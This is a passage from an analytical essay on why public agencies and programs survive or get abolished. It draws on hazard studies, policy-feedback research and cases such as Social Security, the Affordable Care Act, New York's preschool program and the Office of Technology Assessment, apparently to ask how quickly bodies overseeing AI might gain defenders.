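| 9 to 18 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Over 18 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

They explain the dangerous years with a version of the "adolescence" hypothesis, in which an agency loses its protector when the president who founded it leaves office. They argue that agencies compete for limited money and attention, and they find that the hazard begins to rise once there are more than 66 independent agencies. Nearly all of the added hazard falls on agencies whose founding president has left office.

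Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and the table gives a reason to agree. If the founder's departure caused the peak in risk between ages three and nine, adjusting for it should flatten the peak, but the peak gets slightly higher. They also chose the age bands that fitted the data best, which tends to exaggerate the differences between bands. The drop after age nine appears in both columns, but the estimated risk for the oldest agencies depends heavily on the adjustments.

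The New Deal bodies are a harder problem for the idea. Franklin Roosevelt founded them and remained president until 1945, but his presence did not prevent 30 of the 47 closures from happening by 1943, according to the closing dates that Boin and colleagues list.

Studies of when Congress repeals laws give more support to the idea that party matters. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) built a database of major repeals and modelled how long laws last before repeal. Their article *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, repeal becomes more likely as voters gradually remove the coalition that passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate are further apart.

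The risk to a law can therefore rise with age for some time, because its authors take years to leave Congress. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that repeals come in bursts, when a united party takes power after a long period in the minority. By then the party has accumulated agencies it wants to close, and these can be of any age. Their example is the Republican majority elected in 1994. Under that majority, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment at age 23, the Bureau of Mines at 85 and the Interstate Commerce Commission at 108.

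### Traces of sorting

Sorting is easiest to see where governments created some bodies for a short-term purpose. In Greasley and Hanretty's model, a new public corporation has about 14 times the risk of an advisory body, but the difference nearly disappears by age five. Some of these corporations existed only until the government could sell them. Eastern Electricity, for example, was a public company for one year before it was privatised. Once such companies had been sold, most of those left were ones that ministers had no immediate plan to sell, so the risk fell steeply without anybody having to organise to defend them.

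The eight New Deal bodies that dealt with poverty and unemployment lasted 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the others. Boin and colleagues found that these relief bodies faced less risk than the rest until they were almost five years old, and more afterwards.

The Works Progress Administration belonged to this group. It gave jobs to millions of people, and it closed after about seven years as the war economy gave them other work. Even so many clients give an agency little protection once they no longer need it. When agencies like this close early, a larger share of the survivors have permanent tasks, and that alone lowers the average risk.

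### Looking for the defenders

None of these studies counts an agency's organised supporters from year to year. O'Leary notes that researchers often name an agency's ties to its clients as a cause of survival but have no published measure of those ties. The studies' findings support the constituency explanation only indirectly, and some are evidence against it.

Greasley and Hanretty classified their British bodies into four categories by purpose. Bodies that existed to represent consumers or other groups in government had the highest risk, although they come about as close as a public body can to having a built-in constituency. Regulators had half that risk, even after adjusting for the legal type of body (hazard ratio 0.50, with a range of 0.34 to 0.75 when calculated from the coefficient).

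They attribute the regulators' advantage to credibility. A government that abolishes a regulator may frighten investors, who can no longer rely on the rules staying the same. This could protect a regulator from its first day, even without lobbying by investors. Investors who did lobby would count as a protective constituency, but the data do not record whether any did. The council that represented consumers may also have lacked their support, since many may never have heard of it.

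Greasley and Hanretty's account of the Food Standards Agency is more suggestive. The British government set up the agency in 2000 after a decade of food scares, and some researchers thought this served the large food retailers, who needed customers to trust what they bought. After the 2010 election, the press reported that ministers were thinking of abolishing it. The agency survived and kept responsibility for food safety, but it lost its work on labelling, where it had argued against the retailers' interests, and on checking that food was correctly described. We would expect this result if the retailers had defended only the work they found useful. But Greasley and Hanretty attribute the agency's survival to the government's need for credibility, and they cite no lobbying by retailers to save it.

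Agency size is another indirect test. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that agencies in the smallest quarter by budget had more than three times the risk of the others. A larger budget reaches more recipients and contractors, so constituencies could explain the difference. Large agencies could equally be at lower risk because they are more trouble to close.

They also tested whether agencies can protect themselves by adapting. Agencies that revised their missions in the two years before a relevant change in the law ran a higher risk, while those that revised them in the two years after ran a lower one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agencies won supporters by adjusting their work to what people want, because those that changed their missions early should then last longer.

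The apparent benefit of waiting is suspect, because an agency that a new law has abolished cannot revise its mission afterwards. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues deny that this accounts for the result. In any case, an agency can gain supporters without changing its mission statement, so the test provides little evidence about agencies that do the same job and slowly become useful to more people.

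Money from outside the annual budget may substitute for supporters. James and colleagues found that British agencies were somewhat safer if they depended less on money voted by Parliament. But van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found no such benefit for American agencies with their own revenue.

To tell the four explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same agencies year by year and record more than whether each one still exists.

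| Explanation | An agency's own risk falls when | What to record each year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It adds to a good record | Failures, scandals and successes |
| Changes of party | It survives a hostile government | Who holds power, and attempts at abolition |
| Sorting | Its own risk does not fall | Attempts at abolition, alongside the agency's features at creation |
| Constituencies | More groups become willing to defend it | Testimony, lobbying and letters from outside groups |

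Attempts at abolition are especially useful to study because they are more common than closures. If the same agency faces fewer serious attempts as it ages, sorting, in which weak agencies close early and stronger ones survive, can't be the whole explanation. If attempts drop soon after new groups begin to back the agency, and not after a change of party or a run of good years, that would be decent evidence that its constituency protects it.

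Even with these data, a simple comparison could make defenders look harmful to an agency's survival, because groups often mobilise only when an agency is threatened. Researchers would need cases where an agency gained supporters for a reason unrelated to any threat, for example because a new formula extended its grants to states that had never received them.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In 2025 the second Trump administration cut agencies of every age. These cuts reduced agencies' capacity rather than terminating them, so they don't test the hazard rate, but they roughly indicate whether age protects an agency from a determined president. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10% that year, according to American University's *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce* (2026), and the effects were worst in agencies that the administration disliked.

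The largest cuts did not fall on the youngest organisations. Government Executive (2026) reported that the Department of Education, about 45 years old, had lost 69% of its staff, while the Department of Housing and Urban Development (about 60) and the National Science Foundation (about 75) had each lost about 40%. The Department of Homeland Security, the youngest cabinet department at 22, had the smallest cut.

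Three agencies inside that department are a better comparison because they all opened in 2003 under the same law. Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection added many employees, while Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles legal immigration, shrank. Their shared age can't explain the difference, and the most obvious possible explanation is the president's priorities.

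These few departments show that an agency could face very deep cuts despite decades of existence and whatever supporters it had gained. They can't show that age gave no protection at all, since the older departments might have lost even more without it. Support in Congress wasn't enough either. *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, describes how Congress's funding bills for 2026 largely rejected the administration's proposed budget cuts. The president had asked for 37% less for the National Park Service, and a bipartisan bill reduced the cut to 2%. But the administration had been cutting staff without waiting for Congress, in some agencies by more than its own budget had proposed and in others where its budget had proposed no staff cuts.

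## How policies create their own defenders, and how long it takes

Research on policy feedback examines the people who try to keep agencies open, whom survival studies don't count. Policy feedback is the effect that an existing policy has on the groups, beliefs and political activity that later decide its fate. Most of this research covers programs that give people money or services, such as pensions, health insurance and preschool. These programs should attract defenders more easily than most agencies do, so if defenders gather at a roughly known pace anywhere, they should do so here.

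### Money, beliefs and investments

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, described two ways a policy gains supporters, one of which is by providing resources. A program gives people benefits they want to keep, and it may also give them the means to defend those benefits. For example, Sweden put trade unions in charge of unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. Pierson expected such effects to matter most where few groups exist yet, because later rivals find it hard to displace a group with even a small early lead.

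The other way policies create defenders is by changing what people believe. Most people know little about how a given law affects them, but they can learn this by using a program. A pensioner who receives a monthly cheque can see that her income depends on Congress and that other pensioners' incomes do too. This works only if people notice the benefit and know where it comes from. The Obama administration cut payroll taxes for the middle class in 2009, but EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021) reports that few Americans knew about it by the 2010 elections.

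Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, emphasises a third route, investment. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he said that policies last longer when firms or consumers make hard-to-reverse investments that depend on the policy continuing. A hospital might hire staff because a new law has given more of its patients insurance. Repeal would leave the hospital with the wage bill and fewer paying patients, so it has a reason to lobby against it. A state government that has built its budget around federal money is in a similar position.

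Pierson had already described a version of this, which he called lock-in. Since 1939, American workers' Social Security contributions have paid for the pensions of people already retired. If the country switched to private savings, one generation would have to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson argues that this made privatisation unthinkable under Reagan. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments kept replacing each other in the 1960s and 1970s, and no earnings-related state pension had time to mature. Margaret Thatcher's government could therefore shift much more of the country's pension provision to the private sector.

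The cost of switching can protect a program even if nobody lobbies for it. This lock-in produces a constituency that defends the program only if the people who have invested organise. Lock-in is also hard to observe, because politicians tend not to propose changes they know would be ruinously expensive.

These routes can take very different amounts of time. A payment gives its recipients something to lose in the first month, but pension lock-in takes decades because people have to pay in for years and then retire. Pierson wrote that nobody knew how common feedback effects were or when to expect them. In *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks*, the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell (2020) still treated the time they take to appear as an open question 27 years later.

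Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that programs are most vulnerable in their first decade, and that legislators should try to make weaker programs last at least that long because those programs may need the time to become established. But his evidence, which includes work by Berry and colleagues and by Ragusa and Birkhead, is research on when programs end and when Congress repeals laws, and it can't show when programs gain supporters.

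### Social Security's slow start

Before people organise to defend a new law, its benefits have to reach them, they have to connect those benefits with the government, someone has to organise them, and they have to see a reason to act. Each step can add years, and Social Security was slow at most of them.

Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, and monthly payments began in 1940. Few people received benefits until the 1950s, according to Harvard Magazine's *Making Things Happen* (2003), in which Campbell says the program turned older people into a political powerhouse. *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of Campbell's book *How Policies Make Citizens*, reports that older Americans were less politically active than younger ones in the 1950s. The program reached nearly all older people only in the 1970s. Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages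 Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* reports that by the early 1980s older Americans had overtaken younger people in voting, giving to campaigns and contacting officials.

So older people became the most active age group more than 45 years after the act, but perhaps only ten years after almost all of them were covered. Campbell gives three reasons for the change. Pensions and, from 1965, Medicare (federal health insurance for older people) gave them the income, health and free time to take part in politics. Their dependence on the government gave them a reason to follow politics. And because the programs treated everyone over a certain age as one group, parties and lobbies could easily appeal to them.

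Other things changed over those decades too, so the rise in activity doesn't prove the program caused it. Campbell's better evidence comes from comparing richer and poorer pensioners. Richer people are usually more active in politics, but poorer pensioners depend more on Social Security. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older people got over 80% of their income from it, compared with 18% for the richest fifth. If the program itself moves people to act, poorer pensioners should be more active than richer ones when Social Security is the issue.

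Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, tested this with three national surveys. She used a 1981 Roper poll to measure interest in the news, a 1990 study to measure letters, votes and donations related to Social Security, and the 1996 National Election Study to see whom the parties contacted. Poorer pensioners were indeed more likely than richer ones to write to officials about the program. This reverses the usual pattern, and a general rise in older people's wealth or education wouldn't explain it.

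In the Roper poll, 81% of people aged 65 and over followed news about Social Security closely, compared with 54% of younger adults. Roper took the poll in the year Reagan tried to cut the program, so interest may have been unusually high. The 1990 study doesn't show when people wrote their letters either, since it asked whether they had *ever* contacted an official to complain about their payments. Campbell's surveys are good evidence of who defends Social Security, but they provide little evidence of when those people became willing to.

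The clearest example of older people defending Social Security is from 1981, when the program was 46 years old. The Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees and delaying cost-of-living increases. Older people sent Congress a surge of letters, and the proposals soon disappeared.

Signs of support appeared well before that. Yellin's *Bringing the Constituents Back In* describes huge letter-writing campaigns by ordinary Americans in the 1950s, which earlier historians had overlooked. Congress was repeatedly expanding the program at the time, so the letters show public interest more than a defence against cuts. Still, they came about thirty years before older people became the most active age group. A program doesn't need most of its recipients to be active if a minority of them write many letters.

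Payments can also affect voting much sooner, and can turn voters against the politicians who enacted them. Old Age Assistance, a separate program in the 1935 act, paid pensions to poor older people. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that it mobilised older Republicans who received it and reduced Roosevelt's vote in Republican-leaning counties. Roosevelt last ran in 1944, so this happened within nine years of the act.

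### Who pays to organise the defenders

The main pensioners' association, the American Association of Retired Persons (AARP), began in 1958, according to *AARP's History*. That was 23 years after the Social Security Act, but AARP grew out of an association of retired teachers that began in 1947, 12 years after the Act. Any estimate of how long the program took to create its lobby therefore depends on which founding date is used.

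A deeper problem with using AARP to date the program's defenders is that most of its members didn't join to defend Social Security. The political scientist Jack Walker reported that AARP and the teachers' association grew from about 750,000 members between them in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, or about 23% a year. His *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) attributes this growth to medical insurance, group travel and discounts that older people could get only by joining. Pierson points out that the insurance sold well because public health coverage for older people was inadequate, first because Medicare didn't exist and later because it left gaps. AARP's growth therefore had more to do with services the government didn't provide than with Social Security pensions.

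The insurance mattered because of a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. If a lobby saves a pension program, every pensioner benefits, including those who paid no dues, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A shared interest is therefore not enough to create a group, and someone has to cover the cost of starting one.

To find out who pays to start interest groups, Walker sent questionnaires in 1980 and 1981 to 913 national membership associations concerned with public policy, leaving out trade unions and individual companies. He received 564 usable replies. Among groups open to any citizen, 89% had needed outside money to start, compared with 34% of groups based in profit-making industries. Wealthy individuals were the most willing to back an untested group. Government agencies were more cautious, and 70% of the groups with government support got it only after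 they were already operating.

Some groups can form much faster. When Congress creates a program that sends money to state or local agencies, federal officials often encourage the people who run those agencies to meet. These administrators already know of one another, and their employers usually pay for the travel. Walker notes that such groups also work to expand support for the program in Congress. He doesn't say how long they typically take to form, but a few dozen state administrators are easier to organise than millions of pensioners.

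Walker's survey also seems to offer direct evidence on timing. More than half of the 46 groups representing older people had begun after 1965, when Congress passed Medicare and the Older Americans Act. Walker concluded that new groups were a consequence of major laws, not a cause. If he is right, most of this lobby appeared within 15 years of those laws.

But the survey reached only groups that still existed in 1980, as Walker warned, and this could account for the whole finding. Suppose that people had started the same number of groups every year for a century, and that 5% of existing groups had folded each year. About 54% of the groups that existed in 1980 would then be less than 15 years old, even if the laws of 1965 had made no difference. We don't know how often groups actually folded. Walker also cites a history that dates the start of the boom in older people's groups to the late 1950s,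 before either law, so some of the groups may have been part of the coalition that got the laws passed.

### The Affordable Care Act before and after the repeal attempt

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, is a better-measured case because researchers interviewed the same people before and after its opponents gained the power to repeal it. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the law struggled at first partly because some of its burdens, including the requirement to buy insurance, were visible early, while its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. Partisanship also discouraged Republicans from enrolling in the law's insurance plans, so some people who could have benefited never did.

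Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022), in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, surveyed 1,200 adults in the autumn of 2010, with 1,000 from a national random sample and another 200 from households with incomes under $35,000. They surveyed the group again every two years until 2018, and 524 took part in all five rounds. Each time, respondents rated the law from 1 (strongly unfavourable) to 9 (strongly favourable) and said how much health care mattered to their choice of candidate.

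Until 2016 people's ratings of the Affordable Care Act depended heavily on their party. The House voted more than 50 times to repeal the law, but the votes posed little danger while Obama was president. After the 2016 elections, Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. In 2017 the House voted for repeal again, and the Senate came within one vote of removing critical parts of the law.

By the autumn of 2018 support had grown most among people who had been unenthusiastic about the law. The predicted rating of strong Republicans rose from about 3 to about 4, while that of strong Democrats, at about 6, changed less. Before the threat, income had made no clear difference to people's ratings. In 2018 the ratings of people on low incomes rose by about 0.65 points relative to everyone else's. People who said the law had done nothing for their own access to care now rated it about as highly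 as those who said it had helped them a great deal.

Mettler and colleagues suggest two reasons. A threat draws attention to benefits that people had taken for granted or hadn't noticed, and people tend to react more strongly to losing something than to gaining it. The threat also changed how people said they would vote, with health care becoming more important to strong Democrats in choosing a candidate and less important to strong Republicans.

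The study has no direct measure of threat. It compares 2018 with the earlier years, so anything else that changed people's views between the autumns of 2016 and 2018 would look like an effect of the repeal attempt. People on low incomes moved most, which fits the threat explanation, since they had the most to lose. But these are changes in opinion and reported voting priorities, not in organised support.

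They do count against Jacobs and Mettler's fear, in *Why public opinion on ObamaCare should worry us all*, that partisanship might have broken the feedback process altogether. But *Stability and policy threats* (2024) finds that party and race still shape opinion of the law after more than a decade.

Some of the ACA's most effective defenders came from the constituency of a much older program. Patashnik credits Medicaid, which the ACA had expanded, with helping to save the law. Medicaid had existed since 1965, and governors, hospitals and insurers all had a stake in it. Hospitals and governors already knew how to lobby for it. By attaching new benefits to Medicaid, Congress gave the ACA a constituency that had taken half a century to build.

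These defenders did not protect every part of the law. Congress eliminated the tax penalty for going without insurance, a tax on expensive health plans, and a board meant to control Medicare's costs. Economists had considered the cost controls among the most important parts of the law, but those controls had few organised beneficiaries. The ban on charging people more because of an existing illness, which had been popular from the start, survived.

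### New York City's preschool program

In 2014 New York City began offering free, full preschool places to every four-year-old, and later extended the program to many three-year-olds. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) published an account by the official who led the program until 2021. The account draws on city enrolment data and interviews with leading advocates and officials, and does not compare New York with another city.

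Between 2014 and 2021, the city's team did not foster any new organised groups to support the program, although by the standards of policy feedback the program was doing almost everything right. More than 500,000 children took part, and families throughout the city saw results within two years. Parents could choose among schools and local childcare centres, and the city advertised the program heavily as a public service.

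Eric Adams became mayor in 2022, and his administration stopped the expansion for three-year-olds, cut nearly $300 million from the budget and broke up the team that helped families enrol. That year parents, childcare providers, activists and former staff began to organise against the cuts. A parents' group, New Yorkers United for Child Care, started in 2023 and had involved 11,000 people by 2026. A local think tank, the 5BORO Institute, organised business leaders, some of whom were first interested in childcare as a way to fill empty shops. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and Governor Kathy Hochul announced a plan for universal childcare.

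The defence came together so quickly partly because many of its organisers already knew the program well. Former officials helped to set up the parents' group and recruit business leaders, and one of the activists wrote the Roosevelt Institute study. These organisers were outside the agency's leadership by then, so they count as part of a protective constituency, but they were also members of the creating coalition who had lost power. The program's own effect is easier to see in the parents, who had come to expect preschool as they expected school.

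Some childcare providers did not defend the program even though it paid them. They wouldn't rally against the cuts or for a universal system because they feared having to do more without enough money. They campaigned for better pay and for the city to pay its bills on time.

The cuts also show how the investment route can work in reverse. Once parents doubted that there would be a public place for their three-year-old, some paid non-refundable deposits for private care, which gave them less reason to fight for the program. The Roosevelt Institute describes a spiral in which falling demand became an excuse for more cuts, but its own figures give little evidence of one. Preschool enrolment rose from 57,315 children in 2021–22 to 59,182 two years later. This steady enrolment may have helped the program's defenders, because tens of thousands of families still had something to lose.

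The parents' campaign may have helped make childcare an election issue, but a single case can't show whether the program would have recovered without it. Childcare costs were rising for middle-class families as well as poor ones, which made the subject popular, and the expansion came only after voters had replaced the mayor.

### When a threat sets the date

The ACA and the preschool program both seemed to have few defenders until their opponents came to power. An observer could have concluded in 2016 that the ACA had failed to win people over, and would have found no new parents' group defending preschool in 2021. Both situations had changed within two years.

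A threat may reveal a constituency that already existed but had no reason to act, or it may create one by making people care about a benefit they had barely noticed. The ACA panel offers some evidence for the second explanation, because support grew among people who said the law had done nothing for them. New York's parents fit the first explanation better, since they already used and relied on the program.

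If defenders build up steadily over the years, an older program should be safer than a younger one. If threats create them, age matters less than how many people would lose something if the program is attacked. A four-year-old program with a million users could then be better protected than a forty-year-old program with a few thousand.

On either reading, the date of the first defence depends on when the first attack comes. The ACA's defenders became visible seven years after it passed because Republicans did not regain control of both Congress and the presidency until then. New York's preschool program went eight years without an organised defence because Bill de Blasio, the mayor who created it, served for eight years. Both figures measure how long a program's creators kept enough power to protect it.

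The gap between a program's creation and its first defence by supporters is therefore an upper limit on how long they took to become ready. A lower limit requires an earlier attack that drew little response from them. Social Security is the only one of these programs with a clear example. Its own officials did most of the defending during the Second World War, but pensioners defended it in large numbers in 1981. The constituency formed between those dates, and the letters of the 1950s suggest that it was already growing then. The dozens of early House votes against the ACA don't provide a lower limit, because supporters could safely ignore them.

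Opponents are also likely to leave well-defended programs alone. A sample of programs that faced serious attacks would therefore tend to omit those whose constituencies grew fastest, and would overstate how long defenders take to emerge.

| Program | Year created | First organised defence | First serious attack survived | Years from creation to defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, dated by its main lobby | 1935 | 1958, when AARP began | Second World War, with officials as the main defenders | 23 |
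| Social Security, dated by pensioners' response to cuts | 1935 | 1981 | 1981, for an attack that pensioners helped to defeat | 46 |
| Affordable Care Act | 2010 | By 2017, with help from Medicaid's existing allies | 2017 | At most 7 |
| New York City preschool | 2014 | 2022, with a parents' group from 2023 | Cuts that began in 2022 | 8 |

These cases are not a random sample. All three programs survived, and the Roosevelt Institute picked New York's preschool program because it was one of the few recent successes the institute could find. The expanded Child Tax Credit of 2021 reached 39 million families, and Congress let it lapse without much public protest. The table omits it because it has no date for a first organised defence. Leaving out programs like this makes defenders seem to arrive faster and more reliably than they do.

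## Why regulators and testing bodies gain defenders slowly

Pensions, health insurance and preschool give people benefits they would miss if they lost them, but most regulators don't, and neither do bodies that test products or review evidence. The common argument about AI bodies still assumes that regulators and testing bodies gain defenders about as quickly as other agencies.

### Who pays and who benefits

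In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the standard reason to doubt that new regulators quickly gain defenders. He sorted policies by whether people expect the costs and benefits to fall on an organised few or to spread across the public.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The public | Majoritarian politics | Social Security |
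| The public | An organised group | Client politics | Airline regulation from 1938, which kept out competitors |
| An organised group | Another organised group | Interest-group politics | Workplace safety rules, with employers against unions |
| An organised group | The public | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety rules |

Most safety regulators belong in the last row. Their benefits are spread thinly, while the firms that pay to comply know what the rules cost them and already employ lawyers and lobbyists.

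Wilson argues that such laws pass when a skilled campaigner uses a scandal or disaster to stir up the public. Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published an attack on the safety of American cars in 1965. The next year it emerged that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him, and Congress passed a car safety law within months. Public anger has to last only long enough to pass the law, but the agency then needs support for its budget every year. A regulator of this kind therefore starts work facing organised opponents, while its supporters are about to lose interest.

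Some regulators, however, have defenders from the start. Trade unions campaigned for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration before Congress created it in 1970. About ten years later, they fought a Senate bill that would have exempted most workplaces from routine safety inspections, and the bill failed.

Agencies that gain support slowly also don't necessarily close early, as the relatively low termination risk of British regulators showed. Wilson's table predicts who will argue about an agency, which is only one influence on whether a government closes it.

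### Bernstein's life cycle

The political scientist Marver Bernstein described what happens to a regulator after its first allies leave. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he argued that the federal commissions overseeing railways, broadcasting and other industries tended to pass through four stages.

1. Gestation: a grievance builds, often for 20 years or more, until reformers get a law passed.
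2. Youth: the commission is keen to enforce the law, but the reformers think they have won and stop paying attention. The regulated firms keep fighting, often in court.
3. Maturity: without public backing, the commission avoids conflict and begins to see the industry's problems as its own.
4. Old age: the commission mostly protects existing arrangements, and the industry has become its main supporter.

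In Bernstein's account, a regulator eventually gains defenders by giving up much of the work Congress created it to do. He accepted that the stages of his life cycle vary in length, so the cycle gives their order but can't support a figure such as ten years.

The historian Gabriel Kolko objected in 1965 that railway companies had wanted federal regulation from the beginning. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it limits competition. If they were right, some commissions had industry defenders as soon as they were created. In 1978, Kenneth Meier and John Plumlee tested the life-cycle theory against the records of several federal regulators and found only limited support for it.

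Wilson added that the pattern fits regulators of one industry better than regulators of many. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates power stations, car makers and chemical plants, which often want different things, so no single industry is likely to become its main supporter.

Industry support also protected agencies less reliably than Bernstein's last stage implies. Most airlines opposed deregulation in 1978, but Congress still set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had shielded them from competition for forty years.

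### When a policy fails to create supporters

Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) gives seven reasons why a new policy may not produce the supporters its creators hoped for. Three arise when the law is passed, and the other four arise later.

| Stage | Feedback fails when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | No group receives enough to organise around | Planners meant the Model Cities program for about a dozen cities, but 227 congressional districts became eligible with no increase in total funding |
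| Passage | Opponents keep their sources of influence | The Tax Reform Act of 1986 left the rules for passing tax bills alone, and lobbyists won back many loopholes |
| Passage | The law passes narrowly or on party lines | The Affordable Care Act received no Republican votes |
| Later | Supporters don't repair defects | Congress avoided this with Social Security by improving its benefits in 1939 and 1950 |
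| Later | People decide that the policy is failing or out of date | Congress repealed a 1988 expansion of Medicare about a year later, after opponents exaggerated what most pensioners would pay |
| Later | Beneficiaries don't come to see themselves as a group | Veterans who studied under the GI Bill did, and became more active citizens |
| Later | The agency lacks the power to do its job | The housing department could not overcome resistance to its attack on residential segregation |

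Regulators are prone to several of these failures at once. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened bank regulation and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, was meant to make financial crashes less frequent. Patashnik and Zelizer thought this benefit too distant and too widely spread for voters to feel that they relied on it. Meanwhile, 488 companies, trade associations and other organised groups reported lobbying on the law in the first three months of 2011, less than a year after it passed. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 rule deadlines that had passed. Lobbying contributed to the delays, as did Congress's refusal to raise the regulators' budgets by much.

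The seven reasons come from cases that Patashnik and Zelizer chose as illustrations, and they say they were not testing hypotheses. Their list helps explain a failure after it happens, but we can't use it to estimate how often regulators fail to win support.

They also mention policies with diffuse benefits that lasted, including the Clean Air Act. They argue that groups other than the beneficiaries usually defend such policies. These defenders may be companies that earn money by supplying what the law requires. Makers of catalytic converters and other pollution controls formed a trade association in 1976, six years after Congress passed the main version of that act. A regulator can thus fairly quickly gain an industry that depends on its rules, if businesses can make money from compliance.

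### Policies that lose support by working

Galvin and Thurston (2018) argue in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* that policies fail to build their own support more often than politicians expect, and that some reduce it. People who did not get new insurance became less favourable to the Affordable Care Act, and part of that decline came in states that had refused to expand Medicaid. Voters there may have blamed the federal law for their own state's decision.

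*When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2015) describes self-undermining feedback, in which a policy erodes its own political support. One way this happens is that the policy imposes unforeseen losses on groups that are able to organise. Regulators are especially exposed because imposing losses on firms is part of their job.

The Federal Trade Commission was more than sixty years old when it proposed restrictions on television advertising to children in 1978. Around the same time, it was also pursuing funeral homes, used-car dealers and insurers. These businesses had little else in common, but they lobbied Congress together to restrain the commission. In 1980 Congress briefly let the commission's funding lapse, then passed a law limiting its powers over children's advertising. Pursuing so many industries at once had united the commission's opponents far more than its supporters,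 and its age did little to protect it.

If a rule prevents bank failures for ten years, voters may conclude that it is no longer necessary. Patashnik and Zelizer raised this possibility for Dodd-Frank, which was easy to portray as a response to a crisis long past.

### Firms that prefer one rule-maker

Some regulated firms come to want a regulator. In the mid-1960s, California was setting its own limits on car exhaust and other states were considering theirs. Car makers had resisted pollution rules, but they preferred a single national standard to many state ones, so they came to support federal regulation. A 1967 law barred every state except California from setting its own standards for new cars.

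Firms can start supporting an agency long before it reaches what Bernstein called old age, because their support depends on the alternatives they face. They have much more reason to defend a federal agency if abolishing it would leave them with fifty sets of state rules than if it would leave them with no rules at all.

Firms that have already spent money complying with a rule can also gain a stake in keeping it. After airline deregulation, carriers rebuilt their businesses around competition, and those that couldn't adapt merged or failed, so few wanted to return to regulation. Patashnik and Zelizer looked for something similar among banks three years after Dodd-Frank. Large banks were planning how to separate their trading from their ordinary banking, but bills in Congress would have removed that requirement. Patashnik and Zelizer concluded that the industry seemed to want a weaker law,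 with looser limits on its most profitable investments and enough supervision left to reassure the public.

Firms like these would oppose closing the regulator but support cutting its powers. They count as defenders against termination, but they may speed up the regulator's loss of capacity. The more it relies on them, the harder it becomes to enforce a rule they dislike.

### Bodies that produce evidence

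A body that only produces evidence imposes no rules, so it should begin with fewer opponents than a regulator. But it also has fewer potential defenders, because people who use one report seldom depend on getting the next. The 2010 review of British public bodies treated advisory bodies harshly, perhaps for similar reasons.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, tried to stay neutral. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and its reports usually set out options and left the choice to Congress. Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office adopted this neutrality to survive among politicians with opposed interests. Some of its findings still made enemies. A 1984 paper for the office angered supporters of Reagan's missile defence program by concluding that a near-perfect shield against nuclear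 missiles was too remote a prospect to guide policy.

The Office of Technology Assessment cost only about $22 million a year, but in 1995 the new Republican majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending too. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, persuaded the House to keep the work going with money from the Library of Congress, but the final bill left this out. Congress stopped funding the office without repealing the law that created it. After 23 years, the office had defenders in both parties, but too few to save it. Most were legislators who valued its reports, and hardly any voters would have noticed its closure.

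The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, AHRQ's predecessor, made enemies much faster. Researchers it funded had found little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the back. In December 1994 the agency published a guideline that recommended against surgery for most people with new lower back pain. The North American Spine Society attacked the research, a back surgeon founded a lobby group that campaigned against the agency, and a maker of surgical screws sued to block the guideline. Patients who would be spared an unnecessary operation gained the most, but they could not know they had been spared one.

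The agency survived the House's attempt to defund it in 1995, but it lost roughly a fifth of its budget and gave up writing guidelines. From 1997 it paid university and other research centers to review the evidence on medical questions, many of them proposed by professional societies and insurers. These organisations could then use the reviews to write their own guidelines. By the time Congress reauthorised it in 1999, the agency had made itself useful to groups that could lobby for it, much as a commission does in Bernstein's third stage, but in exchange it had stopped issuing its own recommendations to doctors.

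### Two programs from one law

Comparing two programs at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, avoids some of the differences between these cases. Congress created both in the same 1988 trade law, and neither regulates anyone. NIST now also houses the US AI center.

The Advanced Technology Program (ATP) shared the cost of risky early research with companies. Its annual funding grew from $36 million in fiscal year 1991 to $340.5 million in 1995 (Schacht, *The Advanced Technology Program*, 2008). The Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) paid for local centers that gave small manufacturers technical and business advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2021), the two programs made up more than half of NIST's budget in 1995, and opponents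 then proposed eliminating both.

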